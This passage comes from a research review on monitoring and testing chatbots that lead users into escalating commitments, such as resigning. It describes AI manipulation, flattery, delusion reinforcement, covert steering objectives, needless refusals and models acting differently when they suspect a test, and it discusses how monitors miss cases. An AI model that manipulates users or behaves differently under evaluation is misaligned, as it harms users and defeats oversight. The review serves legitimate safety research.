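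Park and colleagues built a harmful reference profile from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful. Each harmful dialogue moves the reference towards its own profile, and each safe one moves it away. GAUGE then computes two scores for a new conversation. One measures how closely the direction of the conversation's profile matches the harmful reference. The other measures how strong the risky emotions are compared with their usual level, and can detect a conversation that is already in a bad state and stays there.

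On a test set of dialogues, the best version of GAUGE had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.59 for Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety filter. This is still weak detection. GAUGE also blocked 281 of 299 harmful requests in a child-safety test, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless requests it would block. It adds only 2–3% to the running time because the model already computes the probabilities it uses.

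GAUGE can flag empathy as harm, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, because a reply like "I understand why you feel hopeless" is full of negative emotion. It would probably miss the harm in version A, where the AI is warm and encouraging throughout. It also scores one reply at a time, so someone would have to keep a running total of its scores to follow a whole conversation. At best, it could add evidence about pressure or mood to a record of who proposed what.

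### TRAJSAFE, a monitor that steps in

The monitors described so far raise an alarm but don't decide how to respond. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) describes one trained to do both. TRAJSAFE is a small language model that reads the conversation and the user's latest message, then either stays silent or writes an instruction telling the assistant how to answer. It has twelve possible actions in five families. The last column of the table shows them adapted to the resignation.

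| Family | What the assistant does | Possible use in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Answers normally, perhaps with a caution | Mentions that the colleague may tell others |
| Probe | Asks what the user means, what their role is or where this is heading | Asks whether the person wants to leave |
| Shape | Gives a more general, partial or safer answer | Orders the list and leaves out the offer of a letter |
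| Divert | Steers to a safer goal or a specialist, or declines but offers related help | Suggests an employment adviser |
| Hard refuse | Declines and explains why | Little use |

Guo and colleagues built it for malicious users. Their test set, HarmAmp, contains 432 harmful scenarios, each with at least three stages, and 446 harmless ones that look risky. GPT-5-mini produced no harmful output when the simulated user asked for everything in one message, but it produced some in 14.4% of the conversations where the user split the goal into stages over multiple turns.

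The monitor learned by trial and error. At each turn, the training program tried two alternative interventions, let the conversation continue from both, and compared how they turned out. The reward was

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

where $h$ is how harmful a classifier judged the finished conversation to be, from 0 to 1, and $s$ rewards well-judged restraint. With a malicious user, $s$ is 0 if the monitor never steps in, 1 if it does so once or twice, and 0.3 lower for each further time. With a harmless user, $s$ is 1 only if the monitor stays silent. A single intervention in a harmless five-turn conversation cuts $s$ to 0.24 and the reward from 1 to 0.62.

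| Assistant | Harmful conversations, without and with TRAJSAFE | Needless refusals, without and with TRAJSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4%, 9.9% | 8.9%, 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4%, 0.8% | 21.2%, 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4%, 0.8% | 12.3%, 15.1% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the ordinary filters let through three times as much harm as TRAJSAFE and caused needless refusals in 55% of harmless conversations. An untrained monitor given only written instructions intervened on about 95% of harmless turns, so training clearly reduced needless interventions. TRAJSAFE made each turn 34% slower. All the users were simulated, the conversations lasted a single session, and none of the three assistants is a current leading model.

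Guo and colleagues describe a conversation with a parent who wants to put spyware on a teenager's phone, in which the monitor's interventions depended on the parent's intent. It intervened on the two requests for secret surveillance but not on the three about open parental controls.

### What AI-led cases would need instead

The same reward would train TRAJSAFE to ignore version A. The person wants nothing harmful, so the conversation counts as harmless, and a resignation letter is harmless too. Over five turns, staying silent would receive the full reward of 1, while one well-timed question about whether the person wants to leave would receive 0.62.

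A developer adapting the method would have to label conversations by who led them instead of by what the user intended. The harm score would have to measure the weight of AI-led steps outside the person's stated aim, with some protection against an AI that learns to coax the person into proposing those steps. The monitor would also have to act later, because TRAJSAFE reads the user's message and gives its instruction before the assistant writes anything, so it can't check whether the reply contains a new offer. Training would need simulated users whose goals can shift under the AI's influence, whereas TRAJSAFE's simulated users pursue a fixed goal.

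Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *CompanionSafe* by training a monitor on the AI's own failures. They had ten language models play companions to simulated users, and a judge model found the first harmful reply in each conversation that had one. They used the conversation ending with the previous reply as a safe training example, and the conversation ending with the harmful reply as an unsafe one. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the AI's first reply was safe and a later one was harmful, although the simulated users had instructions to apply pressure.

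The resulting monitor detects some harms much better than others. Its F1 score, which combines how many cases it finds with how many of its alarms are right, is 78 out of 100 for controlling behaviour but 46 for manipulation. On the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe, two general-purpose models with no special training did slightly better. The labelling method also assumes that there is a first offending reply. In version A, each reply is defensible by itself, so a judge model looking for the first offending one might choose the offer of the letter, the suggestion to tell a colleague, or none.

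### Most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor will be wrong most of the time if it looks for something rare. Take a prevalence of 1 in 6,000, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for action distortion. Nobody has measured how common AI-led escalation is, so this figure is only a stand-in. Suppose a detector finds 95% of true cases and correctly clears 99% of the rest. In 6 million conversations there are 1,000 true cases, and it finds 950. It also flags 1% of the other 5,999,000, which is 59,990. The share of alarms that are right is

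$$\frac{950}{950 + 59{,}990} \approx 1.6\%$$

Published results look far better because test sets contain many more positive cases. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tested a supervisor called SHIELD on single exchanges, 12.9% of which were inappropriate. *Peak + Accumulation* used 588 attacks and 10,066 ordinary conversations. The last column below shows both results recalculated for the lower prevalence.

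| Detector | True cases found | False alarm rate | Alarms that are right in its own test | Alarms that are right at 1 in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Zion and colleagues | 59.4% | 5.1% | 63% | 0.2% |
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 90.8% | 1.2% | 82% | 1.2% |

The detector in the example would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 6,300 for half of its alarms to be right. Checking every reply makes this harder. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation with thirty replies has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

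If a second detector with the same accuracy checked only the flagged conversations and made unrelated errors, about 60% of the remaining alarms would be correct, and the pair would still find 90% of true cases. The real gain would be smaller, because two models reading the same transcript will often make the same mistake. The share of correct alarms also depends on what counts as a case. At 1 in 113, the rate for moderate potential, 46% of the original detector's alarms would be correct without a second check.

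Whether 1.6% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. In the example, one unnecessary question would take each of the 60,000 people a few seconds, while a five-minute human review of each flagged conversation would take about 5,000 hours in total.

### After an alarm

Because there are so many false alarms, the first response should do no harm if the monitor is wrong. The mildest response is for the AI to do what the person asked and leave out the new proposal. In version A, it would finish the letter without bringing up the colleague.

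The AI could also restate the original aim: "You came for help with a list of complaints, and since then I've suggested a letter. Is leaving what you want, or do you want something at work to change?" This tells the person, who may not have noticed, that the letter was the AI's idea. If they have already decided, they can easily say so. Adding that they are free to refuse is considerate, but it is unclear from the better studies of that phrase whether it changes what people do.

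The nearest test of such reminders is a small 2026 pilot on unsupported beliefs, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues. They ran twelve-turn conversations with nine simulated personas. Each persona had one conversation in which the chatbot received repeated interventions meant to bring it back to reality (periodic grounding), one in which it received a single safety instruction, and one with neither. Judge models scored how strongly the chatbot confirmed the persona's beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73).

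Periodic grounding and the single instruction differed by only 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher. The pilot therefore gives no reason to think that repeating the reminder is better than giving it once, although 27 conversations are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The judges may also have had hints about which condition each conversation came from. After Liu and colleagues removed the instructions, a simple classifier still identified the condition from the chatbot's text 56% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. No real person took part, and nobody in the conversations had a decision to make.

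A monitor can also warn the person directly. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog beside a chat window that barked when a separate model detected manipulation. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points, for example by praising a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than a nearby alternative. Without the dog, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. With a warning they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%, and the share who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%.

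The figure was 63.0% when people had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. This is some evidence against heavy-handed interruptions, but 30 people per group is too few to show that they work worse. In every group, most participants never flagged a single manipulative message, so the dismissable warning seems to have changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. That warning also appeared about four times per person when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. The result counts only steered recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings also put people off good advice.

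Before a step as serious as sending the letter, the AI could suggest that the user wait until the next day or talk to someone outside the conversation. That person should be someone the user can tell without becoming more committed, such as a friend in another town or a union adviser. The colleague in version A would not be suitable, because telling the colleague is itself a commitment step.

Ending the conversation is a riskier response. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the session gets difficult, and points to research linking premature endings in therapy with worse outcomes. That research concerns human therapists, so it is a reason to test abrupt endings by an AI but doesn't prove that they do harm. Interrupting too often is also risky, because people may find it intrusive and stop using the service.

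Human review makes sense only when the possible harm is serious and imminent. OpenAI uses it for suicide risk. A user can name a trusted contact in advance. If automated monitoring suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify that contact, and trained reviewers may read the conversation. It would be hard to justify having strangers read tens of thousands of private conversations to find a few hundred in which the AI led the user toward resigning from a job.

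Neither a monitor nor a reviewer can see the person's state of mind. As Morrin notes, two people can write nearly the same words while one is agitated and fixed on an idea and the other is calm and open to argument, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Asking the person a question gets information that rereading the conversation would not.

### Memory, privacy and who does the monitoring

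A monitor that retains nothing from earlier chats will miss an escalation spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for risk that emerges over time, but the cues it mentions concern the user's distress, not whether the AI is causing the escalation.

Keeping every transcript would create a detailed record of people's private troubles. A monitor could instead store only each step's description, initiator, weight and date. Even this shorter record would reveal, for example, that someone is thinking of leaving their job, which their employer might want to know. Storing only the total weight would be more private, but it would combine unrelated steps, such as one towards resigning and one towards buying a house. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short record on the person's own device, let them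 read and delete it, and accept that the monitor will miss some cases as a result.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a third party should run the monitor because it doesn't share the chatbot developer's incentives. A developer that earns more when people keep chatting has a reason to set the threshold high. Their monitor is separate from the chatbot and uses a model that anyone can download, so in principle it could run on the user's device. In the experiment it ran on the researchers' server, and with 70 billion parameters the model is too large for most laptops. TRAJSAFE has only 3 billion, which suggests that a smaller monitor is feasible, but this hasn't yet been shown for AI-led cases.

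An outside monitor has less access than the developer. GAUGE needs the model's internal probabilities, which companies seldom release in full. Only the developer knows what the product has stored from earlier chats and can reliably hold back a reply before the person sees it, so an outside monitor would usually have to warn the person after the AI's proposal appears. That may still be early enough in version A, where hours could pass between the proposal and the talk with the colleague.

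The two could also divide the work, with the developer, which can stop a reply in time, running the monitor. An outside body would set the weights and the threshold and check a sample of conversations. The sample should include some that raised no alarm, because otherwise nobody would learn how many cases the monitor misses. It could come from people who agree to donate their transcripts, as Morrin proposes for research on mental health, with names removed and strict limits on access. Donors may differ from other users, so the miss rate among them would be only a rough guide to the rate for everyone else.

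## Testing models with simulated users

A monitor can only detect escalation once a real person is in the conversation. A developer can look for it earlier by having the model talk to a simulated user, which is another language model playing the person. No real person is harmed if such a conversation goes badly, so the developer can run hundreds of them. These tests measure the model's propensity to escalate, meaning how often it tries to lead the user into larger commitments, but they can't show how readily real people would follow.

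### Designing the conversation

The scenario should give the person a problem with several reasonable responses. For the resignation example, an opening such as "My manager rewrote my report again and I'm fed up" leaves room for a complaint, a transfer, a holiday or no action. The researcher should list the possible steps and fix their irreversibility weights in advance, so that the results can't influence the weights. The person should also try to reverse a step at some point, as in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), where participants sent a letter and then asked the AI to cancel it.

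The simulated user needs doubts and circumstances but no fixed goal. Its instructions might mention two months' savings, colleagues the person likes and a partner who worries about money. They shouldn't mention resigning, because a model playing a user tends to reveal everything it has been given. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), the simulator tended to put its whole goal in the first message even when told to reveal it gradually. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it act more like a human user raised its score for pacing from 1.30 to 3.08. Leaving resignation out of the instructions is simpler, and it works with models whose internals can't be accessed.

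The researcher also has to choose how readily the simulated user accepts suggestions. Since nobody knows how readily real people do, it makes sense to run the test with a reluctant, an average and an easily persuaded user. A model that proposes sending the letter in all three runs has a stronger tendency to lead than one that proposes it only after the user has quickly accepted several suggestions.

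Published tests last from 4 to 20 turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. Four turns are too few for the resignation example, because the AI would have to propose a new step in almost every reply. Twenty are enough if the user can write as though a day has passed. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots respond to growing attachment, allows this.

Some runs should give the AI a simulated mailbox. An AI that can only write text has to leave the sending to the person, but one with an e-mail tool might send a letter itself. The test should record whether it asks the person before sending anything.

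The conversation should end when the person sends the letter or firmly decides against it, or when it reaches the turn limit. Ending it at the AI's first worrying reply would make every such trajectory finish at its most escalated point, so an AI that suggested sending the letter and then advised sleeping on it would look the same as one that kept pushing.

A judge model that isn't told which kind of user took part then labels each step and who initiated it. The judge can also check whether the AI introduces "a value premise the user hasn't endorsed", a question taken from the instructions Sharma and colleagues gave their judge. For example, an AI would do this by telling the person that self-respect matters more than a salary.

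One judge model isn't enough. Singh and colleagues had two models score the same 800 conversations, and their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Yet the two judges' scores led to opposite conclusions in 10 of the 24 preregistered comparisons, and in seven of those 10 they disagreed about the direction of the effect. The judges used the low end of the rating scale differently, which a rank correlation doesn't detect. The 0.80 also came largely from differences between the chatbots, since the correlation within a single chatbot averaged only 0.47. Asking judges who first proposed the letter, rather than for a rating, should avoid the scale problem, though they make mistakes about that too.

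The main score can be the total weight of the steps the AI proposes, including those the simulated user refuses. Counting refused steps makes the score depend less on how agreeable the simulated user is. Some dependence remains, because an AI is unlikely to suggest sending a letter that the user never let it write.

Existing tools can do much of this. Anthropic has released Bloom, which takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, generates scenarios, and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Researchers would still have to write the description of AI-led escalation and check the resulting labels by hand.

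### Comparing different users

A high score in one kind of conversation could come from the scenario or the simulator rather than the assistant, so the test needs several comparisons. One uses a restrained assistant, which is the same model instructed to help only with what the person asks. The others change the user or the subject.

| Test arm | What the simulated user does | Evidence that the model leads |
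|---|---|---|
| Leading user | Proposes each step towards resigning | The AI proposes a heavier step before the user raises it |
| Neutral user | Describes the problem and answers questions, but proposes no step | The AI's proposals grow heavier, and their total weight exceeds the restrained assistant's |
| Hesitant user | Behaves like the neutral user, but voices doubt after each proposal | The AI repeats the proposal or moves to a heavier one in its next reply |
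| Benign ladder | Wants to get fitter, but proposes no step | The AI proposes steps towards resigning as readily as steps towards exercising |

A simulated user who pushes for each next step may well end up resigning, but this is user-led escalation unless the AI suggests a bigger commitment before the user does. A model that agrees with everything could still do harm in this arm of the test, and that harm needs a separate measure.

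The neutral user gives the clearest evidence, because every step has to come from the AI. The hesitant user shows whether the AI treats doubt as a reason to slow down. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) provides a suitable measure, which is how often the AI still supports a goal when replying to a user who resists it.

The exercise ladder might run from a walk round the block to a weekly class, a running club and a ten-kilometre race, all of which a good coach would propose. If the model proposes each next step in both conversations, it probably does so out of general habit. If it does so for exercise but holds back on resigning, it is taking the stakes into account. A model that proposes nothing in either case may just be unhelpful. Since exercise differs from resigning in many ways, a closer comparison would keep the resignation but give the person a contractual right to return within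 three months.

The test should also include a model that the researcher has told to lead the escalation. If the test can't detect AI-led escalation when it is certainly there, finding none in other models means little. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* planted steering in this way, through information that a service provider gave the assistant. With GPT-5 as both assistant and simulated user, the share of tasks in which the user gave final authorisation rose from 8% to 24%.

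The number of conversations matters too. Suppose the tested model proposes sending the letter to 30% of neutral users and the restrained assistant does so to 10%. With 100 conversations each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.20 \pm 0.11$$

With 14 conversations each, it is 0.20 ± 0.29, so the same difference could be chance.

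### An audit of 810 conversations

None of the published tests described here has all these arms. The one that comes closest to a full set of controls is from mental health research. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (first released in February 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities with six intents to make 30 user profiles. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The intents were to have a belief confirmed, get reassurance, become emotionally close to the chatbot, get help with a risky action, play down symptoms or glorify an extreme state. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, for at most ten turns per conversation.

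Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and judge models scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). To check the scores for single replies, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, without knowing the judge's scores or which chatbot had replied. The judge's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with each other, but doctors don't agree closely on what counts as a worrying reply.

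Concern rose as the conversations went on. A clustering algorithm sorted the trajectories into four types:

- Low risk, with almost no increase.
- Gradual escalation, with concern building up over several turns.
- Early escalation, with concern appearing after the first turn and staying high.
- Recovery, with concern rising and then falling.

The boundaries between these types are blurred. Four groups fit best among the numbers the researchers tried, but the separation score was only 0.32, where 1 would mean completely distinct groups. The doctors saw only single exchanges, so their ratings don't validate the types. One psychiatrist, a lead author of the study, scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and agreed well with the judge.

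The audit can't measure how often chatbots escalate on their own, because the simulated users were instructed to draw out a safety failure. The replies presumably grew more concerning partly because the users pushed harder. A psychologically healthy simulated user with the same six intents got less concerning replies, so the user's vulnerability also mattered. When the researchers replayed conversations with one message changed, a calmer message from either the user or the chatbot made later replies less concerning, which suggests that both contributed to the escalation.

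Conversations also stopped once the simulator marked the chatbot as having failed, and the researchers carried the last score forward to turn 10. This could have exaggerated escalation and hidden recoveries, but when they continued the shortened conversations to turn 10, the difference was negligible.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the lowest concern scores of the nine chatbots and Grok 4 the highest. Since Claude models also played the users and judged the replies, the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average concern score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below the next-lowest average in the original audit, 3.02, but the increase shows how much a score can depend on which models play the user and judge the replies.

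### Spiral-Bench and the chat window

Some tests simulate a user who is willing to be led but doesn't try to make the chatbot fail. Paech's *Spiral-Bench* (2025) has Kimi K2, an open model, play a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 marks the chatbot's replies for protective behaviour, such as disagreement, and risky behaviour, such as flattery, escalation and support for delusions. In the first results, from August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*.

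The instructions tell the simulated user to "not be the primary instigator" of delusional thinking, which is close to what a test of AI-led escalation needs. However, many of the opening messages already contain a strange idea. In one, the user has slept two hours and believes that lifts are stopping at the floor they were thinking of. In these cases the user introduces the idea, so the test measures what the chatbot adds to it.

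Two other instructions would have to be removed. The seeker must avoid claiming to do things in real life, and must turn down code and other "artifacts". Under these rules, a seeker playing the unhappy employee could not accept a draft letter or say they had told a colleague.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 14 of the 30 openings to test whether results depend on how researchers access the model. Most automated tests use an API, which lets a program send messages directly to the model. The researchers ran 28 conversations through the API and another 28 in the ordinary ChatGPT window, where research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand. Two assistants graded every reply. The table shows the average number of behaviours per reply, counting each behaviour one to three times depending on its strength.

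| Model and route | Negative behaviour | Of which escalation | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 3.01 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat window | 7.40 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 0.11 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat window | 2.26 | 0.28 | 3.22 |

Testing through the API made the older model look much worse than it did in the product that people used, and the newer one slightly better. The graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the behaviours), but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. Each row is based on 14 conversations, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

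In one conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo "just as a thought experiment" and later offered a fake internal response to go with it. The memo closely resembles the letter that the person in version A "doesn't have to send".

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour through the API, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same over those two months, so a change in the simulator or the judge is unlikely to have caused the shift. OpenAI had probably updated GPT-5 without changing its name. A test result therefore needs a date as well as a model name, and neither of these models is current.

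Results also depend on the choice of persona. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. A developer that tests its model with only one kind of simulated user could easily draw the wrong conclusion about it.

### Manipulation with a hidden objective

Manipulation benchmarks are closer to the subject of the resignation conversation. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, including 200 about life planning. Over four turns, GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses who asked follow-up questions and raised doubts. A GPT-4o judge scored each of 15 tactics, such as false urgency and encouraging dependence, from 0 to 10.

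Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which is some evidence that manipulation doesn't have to increase with ability. Life planning was among the three subjects with the most manipulation. The judge found no flat denials of fact in any of the 13,000 conversations, but it often found flattery and hidden tactics, which are harder for a filter to catch.

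However, each scenario gives the assistant a secret instruction stating its main objective. The scores therefore measure how a model pursues an assigned goal, and the AI in version A has none. Running the same scenarios without the instruction would measure unprompted steering. The wording of the objective matters, since DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its tactics in response to both harmful and harmless instructions.

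Yue and colleagues also found that simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. This doesn't show that real people would give in, because GPT-4o played the user. The same judge also scored both manipulation and resistance, so its general impression of a conversation could have affected both scores.

### When the simulator does the escalating

Two language models can drift towards agreement without a good reason for either to change its position. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models discuss controversial topics for 20 turns, mostly with one assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. A judge model scored each message's agreement with the previous one from −1 to 1. The average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, and hedging fell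 by about three quarters.

A simulated employee who starts out full of doubts may have lost most of them by turn 18, whatever the tested model does, which is a serious problem for a test of escalation. If the AI then proposes sending the letter and the user agrees, the transcript looks as if the AI persuaded the user. People may also become more agreeable during a long conversation, but Ko and Geiping had no human pairs for comparison.

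The restrained assistant shows how far the simulated user goes when no one leads it. Suppose the user sends the letter in 40 of 100 conversations with the tested model and in 25 of 100 with the restrained assistant. Only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence of the model's influence on the simulator.

Even this subtraction is imperfect, because the amount of drift depends on which models are paired. Ko and Geiping compared where each model ended up when talking to a copy of itself and when talking to a different model. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual style and position, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter. Using GPT-4.1 nano as the simulated user would probably make every tested model look more influential. It is safer to repeat the test with one simulator that moves easily towards its partner and one that moves little.

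Within each run of the test, all models should face the same simulator. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does this, and five experts first rated the realism of six candidate simulators without knowing which was which. In the mental-health audit, doctors rated the realism of the exchanges at 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a simulator can write just like a worried employee and still give in far more easily than a real one would.

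A simulated user can also lose track of the situation. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently while still typing. Its instructions prohibited pretending to do things in real life. ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

### Keeping the person in character

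This gradual loss of an assigned character is called persona drift, and researchers have tried several remedies. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD describing their school day to a friend. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, and judge models repeatedly rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire.

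Repeating the model's full character description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. The most effective method, which used another model to compare recent behaviour with the original character and write a specific correction, reduced drift by 87%. That figure may be too optimistic, because the correcting model saw the same questionnaire ratings that the researchers used to measure success. None of the methods eliminated drift, and the researchers found no evidence that waiting for signs of it worked better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

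In an escalation test, a strong remedy could hide the effect being measured. If the simulated employee keeps receiving the hidden message "You are still unsure about leaving", the employee will stay unsure however hard the AI pushes. The reminders should restore only fixed facts, such as the savings, the partner's worries and the person's way of writing, and should not mention what the person thinks about leaving.

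A fixed script keeps the simulated user from drifting. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) wrote ten user messages for each of 14 emotional scenarios, including one about burnout and a career crisis, and sent the same messages to three OpenAI models. Scoring every reply revealed failures that averages hid. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis during the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

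But scripts have the same limitation as replayed messages, because a scripted user can't react to an offer the script didn't anticipate. Scripts are useful for comparing what models propose in response to the same words, but a responsive simulator is needed to see where those proposals lead.

*BayesBench* (2026) uses a compromise in which the simulated user reveals fixed pieces of a story in varying styles. After each piece, the researchers ask the tested model a side question that doesn't become part of the conversation. A test of escalation could similarly ask a copy of the simulated user, after every turn, how likely they are to leave the job. If that likelihood rises before the AI has proposed anything, the simulated user is probably drifting on its own.

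The researcher could also ask a copy of the tested model what it thinks the person wants. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) applied this idea to Spiral-Bench and found that all the models increasingly assumed the user wanted emotional support and companionship. These assumptions grew faster when the earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so the researcher needs to keep the side questions and their answers out of it. In the resignation example, the most useful finding would be the turn at which the AI starts to assume that the person wants to leave.

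### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that detects a simulated user might behave more carefully than it would with a real one, and the test would then underestimate how much the model drives the escalation. The test could also overestimate this, because a model that treats the conversation as role-play may urge a fictional employee to resign when it would not urge a real one to do so.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit. Singh and colleagues also report no sign in the replies that any model suspected it wasn't talking to a person. This is weak evidence that the models didn't notice the tests, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The chatbot that accepted messages from an ambulance may have believed them, played along or ignored the inconsistency, and its replies would look much the same in each case.

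A more direct check is to run the neutral-user arm with a notice that the conversation is an evaluation, with a notice that the user is a real customer, and with no notice. If the average weight of the AI's proposals fell from 0.6 to 0.2 under the evaluation notice, its behaviour would clearly depend on whether it treats the conversation as a test. No change would be reassuring, though the model might not have treated the notices as true.

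The researcher can also make the test harder for the model to recognise by starting with the opening of a real conversation, with the person's permission, and letting the simulator take over later. Comparing the results with real conversations would also help. If a model rarely proposes heavy steps to simulated employees but often does in donated transcripts about work, either the test missed something or real users behave differently from simulated ones.

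Paech has published instructions and transcripts, as have Singh and colleagues. This lets others check the work, but the material can also end up in the training data of later models. A developer could then improve its score without changing how its model treats real people. Keeping some scenarios private and replacing them regularly would make that harder.

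## Experiments with human participants

Finding out whether anyone would follow an AI's proposal to send the letter takes real people, because a simulated employee can only show that the AI proposes it. Several research teams have had thousands of paid volunteers talk to persuasive chatbots, then recorded what the participants believed, signed and paid for. A chatbot can clearly change what some people do within ten minutes, but these experiments have hardly tested whether it has more effect when it builds up in small steps.

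### Ten thousand people and a hidden goal

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is the broadest on manipulation. It consists of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 lived in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance task they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and in the health task they compared two food supplements. About a third then read a set of one-sided information cards, while the others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The study therefore compares a biased chatbot with biased reading material.

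In both chat groups, the AI had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the policy. Under explicit steering, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or make things up.

The three outcomes required increasing commitment from participants. The first was belief, which counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. The second was a commitment in principle, which meant signing a petition or agreeing to talk to a financial or health adviser. The third was giving up bonus money (up to $3 in the American policy task) for a campaign group, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and everyone was debriefed afterwards.

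The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, and a ratio of 1 means the chat and the cards worked equally well. In the policy task, 14.7% of the explicitly steered group and 12.1% of the card group donated, which gives an odds ratio of 1.25.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
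|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | 1.04, 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34, 1.25 | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Giving up money | 1.25, 1.25 | 1.52, 1.38 | 1.16, 1.02 |

The AI changed opinions more than actions. In the two lower rows, the confidence intervals exclude 1 only for signing petitions and for investing the bonus. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

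In the health task, the non-explicitly steered AI strengthened the existing preference of 50% of participants, compared with 58% for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model's conversations about health dull, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in this task. They also point out that the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive.

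The raw counts support the second explanation. The cards strengthened beliefs in 17% of cases in finance, 47% in policy and 58% in health, whereas the explicitly steered AI managed 49%, 56% and 59%. On this outcome, the AI's raw rate was lowest in finance, where its odds ratio was highest. Anyone who quotes the 4.76 as a measure of how easily an AI sways investors is largely quoting the weakness of the cards. (For flipped beliefs, finance comes out highest on either count.)

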